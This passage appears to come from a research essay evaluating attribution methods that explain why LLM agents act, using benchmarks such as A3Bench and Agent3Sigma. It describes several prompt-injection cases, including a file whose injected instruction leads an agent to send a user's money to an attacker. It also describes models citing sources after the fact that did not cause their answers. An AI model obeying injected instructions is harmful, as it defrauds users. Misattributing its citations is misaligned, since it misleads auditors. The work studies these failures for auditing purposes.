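When they scored the ranking for the other question against that question's own source, the results rose to 0.695 and 0.506. So the ranking changes with the question, and in the right direction. But a search engine also returns different passages for different questions without measuring how an agent made its decision, so this change alone doesn't show that the ranking reflects what caused the decision.

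### Where information appears and what it does

Liu and colleagues define the right answer by the visible record and call it "distinct from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation". Wallat, Heuss and colleagues had already made a similar distinction for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, if a model names the capital of Germany from what it learned in training and then cites a document that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful.

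Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a model's citations can follow matching words. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. The citation moved this way for 52 of 371 statements (14%) on Natural Questions and for 3% of statements on a set of questions about web pages. Without the added words, the model never cited that passage for those Natural Questions statements. The experiment doesn't show where the answer came from, because the original article was still in the context and the model may have known the answer anyway.

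Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool's output can influence an agent's decision without justifying it, and that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. An auditor may want to know both what influenced an action and what justifies it, and the answers can differ.

Three examples show how a faithful method could do badly on A3Bench. In the first, a shop's agent looks up a customer's email address and gets the error "User not found". The customer supplies a different address, and the agent looks that up. The question is why the agent searched again, and A3Bench's answer key lists the first lookup as the source and the customer's new address as an intermediate step. But the agent could still look up the new address if the first lookup were missing from the record, whereas it would not know that address if the customer's message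 were missing. Leave-one-out would therefore probably rank the message first, which would correctly reflect the effect of deletion but not match the answer key.

In the second, an agent finds the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's order history at step 12, then uses it to update an order at step 17 and the customer's account at step 18. The question asks which step first established the ZIP code used at step 18, so the answer is step 12. The question-conditioned method chose step 17. That is not where the code originated, but the model may well have copied it from there, since step 17 contained the whole address in the required format. Choosing a later copy accounts for 73% of the combined system's errors on parameter questions. Leave-one-out may give both steps a low score, as with the two documents in the payment example.

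The third concerns policies that a model would follow anyway. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* trained three models on cybersecurity documents and compared attribution scores from before and after. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards after training. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. The paper treats this as a failure because the passages still support the answers. But if the scores are meant to show what deleting a passage would do, a lower score is correct when the model no longer needs the passage. For example, GPT-4.1 might ask for confirmation before cancelling a flight even without being told to. The confirmation clause should then score near zero for influence, even though it is the right answer to the policy question.

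### Good scores without the acting model

Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question, the action and the transcript, and asked it to name the source. Claude was right 60% of the time, while the best perturbation method reached 45%. Claude had no access to GPT-4.1, the acting model, and could not measure how it would have responded to a different context. Claude should have struggled if A3Bench tested what GPT-4.1 responded to, so its score suggests that the benchmark tests something else.

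The full version of the paper's own system did slightly better, at 64%, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap (61 to 68% and 57 to 64%). The system combines the rankings of the three small models. If all three agree on the source, which they did for 38% of the questions, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a fourth small model reads the transcript and picks from the other three models' top candidates, so part of this result also comes from reading.

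| Kind of question | Combined small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 86% | 54% |
| Parameter source | 37% | 68% |
| Failure propagation | 42% | 22% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 95% | 99% |

Both did very well on unsafe behaviour, where the source is often an injected instruction that stands out from the surrounding text. Claude's 22% on failures may partly reflect the answer key's convention. Many readers would attribute a second lookup to the error message or the customer's correction rather than to the first lookup.

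The 255 questions about Qwen3.5-9B allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can run the method on the model that acted. Granite models with 2 and 8 billion parameters were much less likely than Qwen3.5-9B to produce the recorded actions when given the same context, yet their gradients ranked the sources better. Liu and colleagues conclude that a proxy can be useful without imitating the acting model. This helps anyone who wants to find the relevant part of a long transcript. The result also suggests that the benchmark measures how well a method finds relevant text, since the model that made the call should otherwise have had an advantage in explaining it. The evidence is not conclusive, because gradients may be noisier in some models than in others.

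### Actions, attacks and refusals

Chen and colleagues published their benchmark of longer runs a month before A3Bench. It contains 1,351 trajectories from AgentDojo and from two parts of Agent3Sigma, a security benchmark whose runs can extend over many turns. The longest trajectory has 97 components, counting a tool call and its result as one. A language model helped annotate one primary cause for each trajectory and, for some unsafe actions, a chain of further steps. The annotations then went through automatic checks, a second round of review by a language model, and human review.

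The answers in this benchmark are labeled as causes, unlike those in A3Bench. But as in A3Bench, annotators identified them from the record, without changing anything and rerunning the agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories may have other plausible explanations. Leave-one-out did better overall in their tests, but the order reverses in part of the data. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the annotated cause first.

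| Behaviour to explain | Trajectories | Revealing | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action that served the user's task | 409 | 0.621 | 0.372 |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 0.341 | 0.541 |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 409 | 0.154 | 0.697 |
| All | 1,349 | 0.369 | 0.537 |

Most actions in a company's logs presumably serve the user's task, so an auditor who checked a random sample might find that revealing is the better method. However, 117 of the A3Bench cases of this kind are trivial, because the action comes straight after the user's instruction and the only other candidate is the system prompt. Both methods got all 117 right. On the other 292, revealing scored 0.47 and leave-one-out 0.12.

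One likely reason is that an agent's own steps soon restate the task. If a user asks for a hotel booking and the agent has already searched for hotels and compared prices, deleting the request may hardly change the probability of the booking. Revealing credits the request because it came first. Leave-one-out's low score for the request could then count as an error even if it accurately measures the effect of deleting the request.

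Distance had a similar effect on the other two behaviours. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the annotated cause 85% of the time when it came immediately before the action and 37% when other steps came between them. For refusals, the figures were 95% and 45%. Later copies of the same information could explain these drops, but so could mistakes by the method or the annotators, who also had more candidates to choose from.

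In these chains, leave-one-out's top three components included between 64% and 90% of the steps through which the agent carried out an unsafe action, depending on the source of the trajectories, but only 21 to 29% of the earlier steps through which the attacker's influence had spread. This makes sense because leave-one-out measures which context the final call still depends on. A retrieved password has to be in the context when the agent sends it, but the conversation that persuaded the agent to retrieve it may no longer matter.

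### Checking the answers by replay

Shah instead tests attribution on small simulations with a built-in cause, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's reading of a transcript. In one simulation, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The estimated Shapley values for those steps were 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step scored about 0. The first two sum to 0.89, close to the true total of 0.91, which is set by the simulation's rules. But these simulations are far simpler than a customer-service conversation.

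For real runs, Shah resamples the agent's decision at one step, continues the run many times and measures how often the bad outcome returns. Shah then selects the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome by a statistically significant amount. In A3Bench, the correct answer is the earliest step at which the basis for the action appears, so the two answers can differ even when both are correct.

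In one of A3Bench's unsafe runs, a user asks an agent to update an address from a file. The file also contains an injected instruction to send money to an attacker and include the name of the user's music subscription. The agent searches the user's transactions, finds a payment of 50.0 for Spotify Premium and sends that amount to the attacker. A3Bench labels the file as the source. Shah's rule would instead pick the decision to send the money if the agent sometimes refused at that point, or the earlier decision to search the transactions if the agent was certain to send the money once it had searched.

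Researchers could use replay to test which of A3Bench's annotated sources also caused the agent's action. Both sets of tasks are simulated, so repeating a payment harms no one, and Qwen3.5-9B is an open model. For each of Qwen3.5-9B's 255 questions, they could remove the annotated source and replay the run, with unaltered replays as a control. Without the injected instruction, the Spotify payment would almost certainly disappear. If the customer gave the correct email address the first time, the agent would probably still look it up, but this would now be the first lookup of the run instead of the second. The researchers would have to decide whether that counts as the same action.
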